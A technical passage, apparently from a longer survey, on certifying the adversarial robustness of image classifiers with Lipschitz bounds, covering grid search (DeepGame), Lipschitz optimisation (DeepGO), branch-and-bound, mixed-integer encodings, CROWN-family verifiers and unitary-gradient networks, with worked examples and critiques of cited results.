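4. On held-out images, measure each network at the required radius, whatever radius it was trained for. Record the shares of correct certified, wrong certified, correct unproven and wrong unproven predictions.
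5. Calculate the average cost of each network. If the cheapest one is at either end of the range, extend the range and repeat.
6. Measure the chosen network again on images that played no part in the choice.

The costs are usually rough guesses, so step 5 is worth repeating with their lowest and highest plausible values. If the same network is best each time, better estimates would not change the decision.

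## Searching the input space with a known constant

Even a well-chosen network makes some correct predictions that are not certified at the required radius. For an image with such a prediction, the certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and any successful attack gives an upper limit. Searching the inputs around the image can bring these limits closer together. Although there are infinitely many such inputs, the Lipschitz bound lets a program determine the predicted class throughout a neighbourhood by testing one input.

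*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) used this idea to replace the infinite set of inputs with a finite grid. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) developed it into DeepGame, a tool that computes upper and lower bounds.

### From grid points to a whole region

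The grid consists of all inputs that differ from the original image by an integer multiple of τ in each value. If n values can change, these points are the corners of n-dimensional cubes with side τ. Each cube's diagonal has Euclidean length τ√n, and every input is within half that distance of the nearest corner.

Suppose that no class score has a Lipschitz constant above ħ. At a grid point with margin g, the prediction cannot change within a distance of g/(2ħ), the certified radius for separately bounded scores. If this radius is at least half a cell diagonal at every grid point, the certified balls around the grid points leave no gaps. The condition is

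τ√n/2 ≤ g/(2ħ), or τ ≤ g/(ħ√n).

The spacing therefore has to shrink in proportion to the margin divided by the constant.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the nearest adversarial grid point is at most half a cell diagonal further away than the true nearest adversarial example. The proof takes three steps:

1. The true nearest example lies within half a diagonal of some grid point.
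2. No class change can occur over that distance, so the grid point is adversarial too.
3. By the triangle inequality, the grid point is at most half a diagonal further from the original image.

The half diagonal corrects an error in the earlier paper, where Wicker and colleagues used balls with a 1-norm radius of τ/2. The centre of a cell is nτ/2 from every corner in that norm, so the balls leave gaps whenever two or more values can change. DeepGame's theorem still has a smaller gap because it considers only grid points inside the search ball. An input near the surface of the ball may be close only to a grid point just outside it, so a correct program has to test those outside points too.

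### Counting the grid points

Suppose that three values can change, the search radius is 0.3 in Euclidean distance, and the margin is 0.5 at the original image and at least 0.5 at every other grid point. With ħ = 10, the largest permitted spacing is 0.5/(10 × 1.732) = 0.0289. Ten steps in each direction, plus half a step beyond the last point, cover the radius of 0.3. Each axis then has 21 points, so the cube enclosing the ball has 21³ = 9,261 points.

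With ħ = 1, the spacing can be 0.289. One step in each direction is enough, so there are 3 points per axis and 27 in the cube. With ħ = 0.8, the original image has a certified radius of 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125, which covers the ball, so no search is necessary.

In general, the number of points per axis is about 2R/τ + 1 for a search radius R. Inserting the largest permitted spacing gives a total of about

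(2Rħ√n/g + 1)ⁿ.

When the first term in the brackets is large, the count grows with the nth power of the constant. Doubling ħ from 10 to 20 in the example increases the count from 9,261 to 79,507, slightly more than the factor of 8 expected from the third power. Under Wu and colleagues' condition, the permitted spacing between grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so the number of points rises with the constant. Their statement that the number of points is inversely proportional to the constant contradicts this condition.

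The dimension n is the exponent in the formula, and it also appears inside the brackets because cells with more dimensions have longer diagonals. The next table keeps the margin at 0.5 and the radius at 0.3 but varies how many input values can change. The last row corresponds to a complete MNIST image.

| Values that can change | ħ = 10 | ħ = 1 | ħ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,261 | 27 | 1 |
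| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 390,625 | 1 |
| 784 | more than 10¹⁹⁸¹ | more than 10¹²¹⁰ | 1 |

At 100,000 network runs per second, the search over eight values would take about 260 days with ħ = 10 and 4 seconds with ħ = 1. For the complete image, the same reduction in the constant makes the search about 10⁷⁷¹ times smaller, but it remains impossible. The cube exaggerates the difficulty, because most of its volume lies outside the ball, but the ball alone contains more than 10³⁰⁰ grid points for ħ = 1. For complete images, a smaller constant is therefore useful mainly when it lets the certificate cover the region without any search.

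### The condition fails at decision boundaries

The margin is zero on a decision boundary and small near it, so the region close to a boundary needs a very fine grid. If the smallest margin in the three-value example is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the grid needs 209 points per axis at ħ = 10, or about 9.1 million in total.

A finer grid does not solve the problem when the search region contains a boundary. If two neighbouring grid points fall in classes A and B, the condition requires A's score to exceed B's by at least ħτ√n at the first point, and B's to exceed A's by at least as much at the second. The gap between the scores would have to change by at least 2ħτ√n over the distance τ between the points, but it can change by at most 2ħτ when each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most ħ. The condition therefore cannot hold at both points under Euclidean distance if the input has two or more values.

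If the condition holds at every grid point, the points all have the same class and the region contains no adversarial example. The theorem can prove a region safe, but its error limit never applies when a search has found an adversarial example, which is when a user would want it.

A program can still bound the distance to the decision boundary by shrinking the region. The largest ball for which the condition holds gives a proven lower bound, and the nearest misclassified grid point gives an upper bound. The two bounds converge as the grid spacing decreases, because the margin has a positive minimum on any ball that does not reach the boundary.

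The earlier theorem depends on a different quantity, the smallest change in the original class's confidence that accompanies a change of class. Wicker and colleagues call this ℓ and require a spacing of at most 2ℓ/ħ. Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so for a continuous network their confidences can be too, and no positive ℓ is small enough for all such pairs. The paper suggests estimating ℓ from the training and test images. This would usually give a positive number, but the change in confidence can be smaller between untested inputs near the boundary.

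### How DeepGame tightens its limits

Even a coarse grid has too many points to list, so DeepGame organises the search as a game that starts from the original image. The first player chooses a feature, meaning a group of pixels, and the second player raises or lowers one value in that group by τ. The game ends when the network's prediction changes or the image leaves the search region. To find the nearest adversarial example, the players cooperate to minimise the final image's distance from the original.

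The program finds upper limits with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of altered images by repeating four steps:

1. Follow moves from the original image, preferring those that have led to short distances or that it has seldom tried.
2. At the end of the known part of the tree, add the possible next moves.
3. From each new image, play random moves until the game ends.
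4. Record the final distance for every image along the path.

Every misclassified image gives a valid upper limit, whatever the Lipschitz constant. The search would find the best grid point only after exploring the full tree. Wicker and colleagues estimate the size of this tree at roughly 1,000²⁰ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet images.

DeepGame computes lower limits with A*, a shortest-path algorithm that always continues from the altered image with the lowest estimated final distance. The estimate is the distance covered so far plus the altered image's certified radius, because the prediction cannot change within that radius. A small Lipschitz constant makes these radii larger, so A* can postpone or avoid many unpromising images. With a very large constant, the radii are close to zero and A* examines images almost in order of distance covered.

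Adding the two distances is correct for the 1-norm if no move undoes an earlier one, but it can overestimate the Euclidean distance. For example, changing two values by one step each moves the image 1.41τ, not 2τ. Wu and colleagues also treat all images reached after the same number of moves as equally far from the original, which is wrong for the same reason. For Euclidean distance, a program can instead use √(a² + h²), where a is the distance covered and h is the certified radius of the altered image. It also needs to use the shortest distance at each depth of the tree rather than assume that all images at that depth are equally far away.

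In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the upper and lower limits stayed far apart. For an MNIST image of a 4, with all 784 pixels free to change, the upper limit was 2.84 after a few iterations and the lower limit was 0.012. Each tree-search iteration typically took minutes, and the time for an A* iteration grew from minutes to hours as the tree expanded. If a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 36/255 on that image, a single run of the network would give the search a starting lower limit about twelve times as high.

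A lower limit for grid points must also be reduced by half a cell diagonal to apply to all inputs. For an input with 784 values, that is 14 grid steps, so the search would have to rule out every grid point within 14 steps of the original before it could give a lower limit above zero. The reported 0.012 is a guarantee for all inputs only if it already includes this reduction.

To measure the effect of dimension, Wu and colleagues divided the same image into ten features and allowed changes to between two and ten of them. Each time, they ran 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the limits widened as more values could change, as expected from the growing number of grid points.

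DeepGame also has a competitive version, in which the first player tries to choose the features that are hardest to attack. The result measures how much an attacker would have to change the image if a defender could restrict the attack to those features. For one CIFAR-10 ship image with ten features, the upper limit fell from 2.38 to 1.75 in three iterations, and the lower limit reached 0.48. These limits are closer together than those for the digit, but each search covers only one feature at a time, and the quantity being bounded is different.

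Finding adversarial examples is much quicker than ruling them out. Wicker and colleagues tested the network that won a competition to classify traffic lights, using images with 37,632 values each. Their tree search took about 0.3 seconds per image and changed the prediction by altering 4.85 values on average. Each value ranges from 0 to 1, so these changes have an average Euclidean length of at most 2.2. They could therefore be far larger than the radii in the tables for Lipschitz networks.

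### Supplying the missing constant

The theorem behind DeepGame requires a known ħ for every class, but the tool does not prove one. Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant exists, work with a chosen step size, and refer users to other methods for estimating the constant. Without a proven value, nobody can tell whether the step is small enough or whether the A* estimates are valid.

A network with a proven Lipschitz bound L satisfies this premise, because no single score can change faster than the full list of scores. If L covers the whole list, the program can also replace 2ħ with √2 · L, which widens the permitted spacing by 41%. In the three-value example with a bound of 10, the search then requires 15 points per axis, or 3,375 in total instead of 9,261. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.354, so searching the ball of radius 0.3 is unnecessary.

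DeepGame measures margins between softmax probabilities, but its proof also works with the scores before the softmax, which can certify a larger radius. In the earlier example, a score margin of 0.40 with L = 1 certified a radius of 0.283. With two classes, the margin between the probabilities is about 0.20. Each probability has a constant of at most one half, like the softmax itself, so the formula with separate constants gives a radius of only 0.20.

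### Lower limits from the ends of an interval

A grid has the same spacing everywhere, although regions with wide margins need fewer tests. Lipschitz global optimisation uses the results of previous tests to choose each new test point. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applied this method to neural networks in a tool called DeepGO.

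Consider a single value x that can vary from a to b, and let w(x) be the gap between two class scores. If w has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, it cannot fall faster than K per unit of distance from either end. The two lines that start at w(a) and w(b) and descend into the interval at this rate meet at a height of

(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

The gap cannot be lower than this anywhere in the interval. If the result is positive, the prediction is safe against this rival. Otherwise, the program tests the network at the point where the lines meet,

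x = (a + b)/2 + (w(a) − w(b))/(2K),

and repeats the calculation for the two smaller intervals.

For example, suppose the interval runs from 0 to 0.3 and the gaps at its ends are 0.5 and 0.3. With K = 2, the lower limit is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so testing the two ends is enough to prove the interval safe. With K = 4, the lower limit is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the program also has to test x = 0.175. If the gap there is 0.36, both smaller intervals have a lower limit of 0.08, and three tests complete the proof. For a single input variable, finding the minimum to within ε takes at most about K(b − a)/(2ε) intervals, so halving K halves the worst-case number of intervals.

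DeepGO handles several input values by nesting these searches. For each test of the first value, it minimises over the second, and for each test of the second, it minimises over the third. If each search needs ten tests, eight values require 10⁸ network runs. The errors also add up, so with a tolerance of 0.05 at each of eight levels, the final result could be off by 0.4. Dividing the total tolerance among the levels keeps the final error within that total.

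The number of neurons affects only how long each run takes. Ruan and colleagues tested six networks with two inputs and between 100 and 1,000 neurons. DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop, while the published times for SHERLOCK, a tool based on constraint solving, ranged from 1.9 seconds to almost ten minutes on a more powerful machine. DeepGO took longest on a network with six layers and only 250 neurons, so the shape of the function mattered more than the size of the network.

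They also trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. For each of 20 images, they varied four groups of eight pixels over the full range from black to white. When one such group varied in an image of a 0, the confidence in the correct class stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. The other classes could share at most 25.64%, so changing those eight pixels could not change the prediction, provided the range was correct. The other 188 pixels stayed fixed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise notes that the number of values that can change restricts the method.

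DeepGO's proof assumes that K is at least the true Lipschitz constant, but the program can estimate K during the search. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring test points and multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the number of tests grows. However, the search may stop before that happens.

Suppose that w is 0.6 everywhere between 0 and 1 except for a narrow V-shaped dip to −0.1 between 0.2 and 0.3. The tests at both ends give 0.6, so the estimated slope is 0, the lower limit is 0.6, and the program marks the interval as safe. With the true constant, 14, the lower limit is −6.4 and the search continues. A proven upper bound on the constant prevents this error, even if it is much too high.

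Later tools have the same weakness. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) updates its constant from sampled slopes by the same rule. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also has to estimate a constant when it uses Lipschitz optimisation to find limits for geometric changes to an image.

Another way to limit the search is to cap the number of pixels an attacker can change, but not the size of each change. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Their tool, L0-TRE, takes every set of t pixels, tests a grid of values for them, and finds the largest drop in the correct class's confidence. Testing only a grid is justified because Lipschitz continuity limits how much the confidence can change between grid points.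 An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples, so the method soon becomes impractical as t grows, even on processors that test many images at once.

L0-TRE raises its lower limit if the set of pixels that most reduces confidence in the correct class leaves the prediction unchanged. This check is not sufficient with three or more classes. One set might reduce the correct class to 40% with both rivals at 30%, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while another reduces it only to 45% but changes the prediction by raising one rival to 55%. The program should instead compare the margins between the correct class and its strongest rival.

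### Dividing the region into boxes

Branch-and-bound also adapts to the margins, but it works with boxes in all dimensions at once. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, used it to find the possible outputs of networks that control machines. For a function J with Lipschitz bound K, they test the centre of a box and calculate

J(centre) − K · (half the box's diagonal).

J cannot fall below this number anywhere in the box. If J is the gap between two class scores, the search proceeds as follows:

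1. If the lower limit is positive for every box, the region is safe against this rival.
2. If J is negative at any centre, the program has found a counterexample and stops.
3. Otherwise, it splits the boxes with the lowest limits along their longest sides and tests the new centres.

To find the minimum of J, the program also discards every box whose lower limit is above the lowest value found so far. The search can reach any tolerance ε, because a box's lower limit is within ε of the value at its centre once its diagonal is at most 2ε/K.

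Large boxes are enough where the margin is wide. With K = 2, a gap of 0.5 at the centre proves a box safe if half its diagonal is less than 0.25, while a gap of 2.5 allows a diagonal five times as long. In three dimensions, that one box replaces 125 small ones. The search needs fine divisions only near a possible boundary, whereas a uniform grid needs them everywhere.

Entesari and colleagues compute K with a local version of LipSDP, the semidefinite method described earlier, so their constant is proven rather than estimated from samples. A constant computed for the original region also holds for every box inside it, so the program solves the slow semidefinite problem only once for each function J. Bounding J on each new box then takes one network run.

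They also tested the effect of a smaller Lipschitz constant. The task was to control an object moving along a line. The network had 15 hidden neurons and took the object's position and speed as inputs. They calculated the reachable states over five time steps for an ordinary network and for one trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant. The times in the table are averages over 100 runs.

| Tolerance | Boxes, ordinary | Boxes, lower constant | Time, ordinary | Time, lower constant |
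|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 200 | 0.99 s | 0.95 s |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 1,500 | 1.20 s | 1.06 s |
| 0.001 | 8,800 | 2,900 | 1.52 s | 1.23 s |

The lower constant reduced the number of boxes by 65% to 82%, but the time by only 4% to 19%. For the ordinary network, going from 1,100 to 8,800 boxes added about half a second, which suggests that around 0.9 seconds went into work that did not depend on the number of boxes, such as computing the constants. The lower constant would therefore save a larger share of the time in a longer search. The paper does not report how much the constant fell or whether the second network controlled the object equally well.

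A second, more recent example from control, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), uses networks with a Lipschitz bound to build Lyapunov functions, which decrease as a system moves towards a stable state. It then checks these functions by branch-and-bound, examining at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 boxes after k rounds of splitting. If each split halves one side of a box, reducing every side to an eighth of its original length takes 6 rounds and up to 127 boxes for two inputs, but 18 rounds and up to 524,287 boxes for six.

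Entesari and colleagues therefore restrict their method to low-dimensional inputs. Their largest example is a drone with six inputs, some of which vary by as little as 0.0002 at the start. Splitting each of an MNIST image's 784 values once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A smaller constant can make some of these splits unnecessary, but the search is still infeasible if most values need even one.

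Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs DeepGame, its predecessor or DeepGO on an image classifier with a proven Lipschitz bound. The most useful test would probably vary a small group of pixels, as DeepGO's experiments did with eight. It could compare networks with similar clean accuracy but different constants, and count the network runs needed to prove or refute the robustness of each prediction that the plain certificate leaves undecided.

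## Running exact verifiers and attacks on Lipschitz-bounded networks

A complete verifier searches the states of the neurons rather than the inputs. Once it fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard software can find the smallest margin over a whole region of inputs. Its running time therefore depends less on the number of input values than a grid search's does, and much more on the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

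### Encoding the network as constraints

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, starts by ignoring the rule that links each ReLU neuron's input to its output. It solves the remaining linear constraints, looks for neurons that break the rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into an on case and an off case only when the repairs keep failing. Even so, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes verifying a small MNIST network with Reluplex as computationally infeasible.

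Mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, states the rule exactly. Let z be a neuron's input, y its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that z can take in the region. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided and gets an unknown a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z. When a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver then minimises the predicted class's margin over each rival class. If every minimum is positive, the prediction is stable. If a minimum is negative, the input that attains it changes the prediction.

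To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets a take fractional values. The pair (z, y) can then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has area ½ · |l| · u. Doubling both l and u quadruples this area, leaving four times as much room for false solutions. A neuron that is always on or always off needs neither the triangle nor the variable a.

### Splitting undecided neurons

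Most recent tools use branch-and-bound on the neurons. They replace each undecided neuron with straight-line bounds, and split a neuron only if the resulting bound on the margin is too low. *SoK* (2020), a survey with later updates, reports that one such tool, α-β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition in 2021 and 2022.

Suppose the margin is ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) + 0.2 and x can vary from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 0.2, but both neurons' inputs can be either positive or negative. The first neuron's output is at least α · 3x for any α between 0 and 1, and the second neuron's output is at most x + 1, the top edge of its triangle. The margin is therefore at least 3αx − x − 0.8. The best choice, α = 1/3, gives a lower bound of −0.8, which does not prove that the margin is positive.

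The tool now splits the second neuron. If it is on, x is at least 0, so the first neuron is on too and the margin is x + 0.2. If it is off, both outputs are 0 and the margin is 0.2. The margin is positive in both branches, which completes the proof. The α in the tool's name refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to multipliers that bring conditions such as x ≥ 0 into the bound.

In the worst case, k undecided neurons produce 2ᵏ branches, about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) nevertheless calls splitting neurons far more efficient than splitting the input region when the input has many dimensions. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the rule for choosing which neuron to split as the main influence on how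 far the method scales.

The order in which a verifier explores branches matters mainly when an adversarial example exists, because if the prediction is stable, the verifier has to cover the whole tree in any order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to favour branches that are deep in the tree and have very negative bounds. On 552 problems, its tool ran up to 15.2 times faster than its competitors on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

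### What determines the running time

The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of an exact verifier's running time. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared two networks with the same architecture but different training, and one took about a hundred times as long to verify as the other. The time depended more on how many neurons the verifier could not prove stable and how many rival classes it could not rule out.

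A small Lipschitz constant can reduce the number of rival classes an exact verifier has to check. In the earlier example of a 1-Lipschitz network, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.40 and "truck" by 0.60. A perturbation of length 0.3 can close a gap of at most √2 · 0.3 ≈ 0.424, so the certificate rules out "truck" and the verifier only has to check "dog".

The constant can also limit the range of each neuron's input. If every layer up to a neuron is 1-Lipschitz and the neuron's weight vector has length at most 1, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change its input by at most ε. At a radius of 36/255, a neuron whose input is 0.2 therefore stays on, at any depth in the network. But the verifier benefits only if it uses this bound, and most tools calculate ranges differently.

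### A rotation that widens every range

Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each neuron separately. Suppose x and y can each vary by w in either direction, and a layer rotates the vector (x, y) by 45 degrees. One of the outputs is (x − y)/√2, which can vary by 2w/√2 = √2·w in either direction. The rotation widens the ranges by a factor of √2, although it preserves the length of every vector.

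This first increase is real, because the corner of a square reaches further along an axis after the turn. A second rotation brings the square back to its original position, with true ranges of ±w, but interval arithmetic does not track the square's shape and widens the ranges again, to ±2w. Twenty such layers turn the square by 900 degrees, or two and a half turns, so the true ranges are still ±w, but the calculated ones are ±1,024w. An uncertainty of ±1/255 in each input grows to about ±4 in the calculation, and 4 is four times the difference between black and white.

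Ranges can grow more in wider layers. Multiplying by an orthogonal 64-by-64 matrix whose entries are all 1/8 or −1/8 widens them eightfold. The growth depends on the sums of the absolute weights into each neuron, which determine the layer's constant in the max norm. If no sum exceeds 1, the layer never widens the ranges, but a layer with a Euclidean constant of 1 still can.

Tools such as α-β-CROWN avoid the error in a purely linear chain because they trace each neuron's formula back to the input, which combines 20 rotations into one. If there are ReLU layers between the rotations, the tools must use a straight-line bound for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. The bound's offset depends on the range computed for that input, so errors in early ranges loosen the later ones.

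Boxes are a particularly poor fit for Euclidean perturbations. The smallest box around a ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners √n · ε from the center, or 55.4ε for a CIFAR image. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting bounds can be up to √n times too loose. Its method also requires the changes at a layer to fit together inside a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which adds one parameter per layer.

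A rough calculation indicates how much this condition can matter. Suppose the inputs to 3,072 neurons in a 1-Lipschitz layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At a radius of 36/255, about 680 of the neurons have inputs close enough to zero to switch. But the squared changes in these inputs can sum to at most the squared radius, so no single perturbation can switch more than about 113 neurons. A verifier that treats the neurons separately has to allow for all 680 switching at once.

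Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, under Euclidean perturbations.

| Method | Predictions proven correct and stable |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN, without splitting | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN, branch-and-bound | 5.0% |
| BICCOS, branch-and-bound with extra constraints | 6.0% |
| Product bound | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The three older verifiers took up to 289 seconds per image and certified far fewer images than the product bound, which took almost no time. With unlimited time, branch-and-bound would settle every image. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds and certified 16 points more than the product bound, so the product bound had failed to certify many stable predictions.

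The group's next paper, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this success depended on the training. It reports that SDP-CROWN works well on networks trained with Lipschitz regularisation but can become much looser on others. A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN must enclose in an axis-aligned one. The enclosing ellipsoid can be too wide in the narrow directions by a factor as large as the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the rescaled matrix. An orthogonal matrix turns a ball into another ball, so this step loses no tightness, even for rotations that make interval arithmetic loose.

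### Sorting activations

Most 1-Lipschitz networks replace ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts activations in pairs, and complete verifiers are seldom designed for it. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reviews eight complete verifiers. Its descriptions list support for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling (which keeps the largest number in each group), but not for sorting.

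A user can rewrite the activation, since

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Each pair then needs only one on-or-off decision, whereas two ReLU neurons can need two. But in interval arithmetic, the range of a − b is as wide as the ranges of a and b combined, so it often includes zero, which leaves the decision open. A sorted pair also always passes on both numbers and their uncertainty, whereas a ReLU neuron that is always off passes on none. Larger groups are harder still, since four numbers have 24 possible orders.

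The closest measurements concern max-pooling. König tested 79 published networks at a max-norm radius of 0.012. On MNIST, at least one of three GPU-based verifiers settled 2,308 of 2,500 problems for ReLU networks without max-pooling, but only 128 of 400 for networks with it. On CIFAR-10, the verifiers settled 64 of 100 max-pooling problems and proved none of the predictions stable. The networks also differed in other ways, so max-pooling may not explain the whole difference.

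### Training for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues tried to make verification faster by changing the network instead of the verifier. They added a term to the training loss for each neuron,

−tanh(1 + u · l),

where l and u are the ends of its range. The product u · l is negative only for an undecided neuron. A range from 1 to 2 gives a penalty of −0.995, while one from −2 to 2 gives +0.995, so training pushes neurons towards being always on or always off.

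They applied this to an adversarially trained MNIST network after making several simpler changes. The results are for a max-norm radius of 0.1, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proven stable and correct | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
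| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely switching neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the other rows had a limit of two minutes. The stability penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST across three radii, with little loss of accuracy, and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty on MNIST cut the number of undecided neurons to 16% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one point.

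Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255. The share of images with a proof rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%, so the network was probably less robust even though it was easier to verify.

Penalising absolute weights produced the largest single improvement. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the solver having fewer variables to handle. The penalty also tends to lower the sums of absolute weights that make intervals grow, so a smaller max-norm constant may have contributed. Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, but researchers still adapt training to them. For example, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) trains networks for verification by branch-and-bound.

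Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether a small Euclidean constant shortens complete verification. The closest evidence, from Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, compares verifiers rather than networks with different Lipschitz constants. They replaced the aligned ellipsoids with more accurate shapes. On five networks without Lipschitz regularisation, their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when they added branch-and-bound.

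A suitable experiment would train one small ReLU architecture with several limits on its product bound, choose versions with similar clean accuracy, and run the same verifier on all of them. It would record the numbers of undecided neurons and branches and the running time, and count unfinished runs instead of dropping them. A fixed radius would favour the more robust networks, so each image should also be tested at a radius such as half the distance to its nearest known adversarial example. Running the verifier both with the neuron ranges it computes itself and with those from the Lipschitz bound would show whether any gain comes from the weights or from giving the verifier the constant.

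### Between the certificate and the attack

An image's distance to the decision boundary is at least the certified radius r and at most the distance d to the nearest adversarial example found so far. If the required radius is below r, the certificate proves that the network is robust at that image, and if it is at least d, the adversarial example proves that it is not. The verifier only needs to search the images for which the required radius is at least r but less than d.

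For an ordinary network, usually only the attack gives a useful limit. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a 56-layer residual network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

To find the exact distance for one image, a program can repeatedly run a complete verifier at the midpoint of the remaining interval. If r = 0.283 and d = 0.60, five runs narrow the interval to 0.01. Starting from zero instead of r would take six runs, so the certificate avoids only one run here. Its main benefit is that it settles many images without running the verifier.

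The L = 4 network from the *LiST* experiments, for example, classified 16.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but without a certificate at radius 36/255, and only these need a verifier. With a limit of two minutes per image, verifying them would take at most 54 hours for the 10,000-image test set, compared with 261 hours for all correctly classified images. Running an attack first would leave fewer images to verify.

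At 36/255, the gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy for this network cannot exceed the same 16.1 points. For L = 128, the gap should be at least 32 points, because the network's accuracy under an attack at the larger radius of 0.5 was still that far above its certified accuracy at 36/255. Measuring the gap directly would require both accuracies at the same radius.

### Classifiers whose score is the distance

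The two limits would be equal if the margin equalled the distance to the boundary. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) extends the signed distance classifier to many classes by requiring that, for every pair of classes, the difference between their scores equal the signed distance to the boundary between them.

Like the signed distance for two classes, such a difference is 1-Lipschitz. The proof by von Berg and colleagues also covers two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. The line segment joining them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the segment's length.

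A signed distance also has a gradient of length 1 wherever it is smooth. The gradient g of the margin m points directly away from the boundary, so the nearest boundary point is x − m · g. This suggests a test for any image that can replace a search with one gradient and one extra run of the network. If the network changes its prediction at x − 1.05m · g, the true distance lies between m and 1.05m.

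A score whose gradient has length 1 does not always equal the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5, then rises again. Its slope is always 1 or −1, but at x = 1.5 the score is 0.5 while the boundary, at x = 0, is 1.5 away. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove that a smooth score with unit gradient equals the distance in some region around the boundary, but they do not say how large that region is. They also note that the only smooth functions with unit gradient everywhere are linear functions plus a constant, which are too simple for most image tasks.

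They therefore design their network to have a unit gradient almost everywhere. Every hidden layer preserves the length of gradients, so no hidden layer can have more outputs than inputs. The network gains channels by moving each 2-by-2 block of pixels into four channels at one position. The last layer can use perpendicular rows of length 1/√2, one per class, so that any two rows are 1 apart. The certified radius is then m rather than m/√2.

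For CIFAR-10, the table compares the certified radius with the distance found by an attack. It gives the average ratio of the two over correctly classified images on which the attack converged. A ratio of 1 would mean that the certificate's lower bound equals the attack's upper bound.

| Network | Normalised images, pixel values unrestricted | Original images, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
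| Cayley layers | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BCOP layers | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| SOC layers | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unitary gradient | 0.96 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

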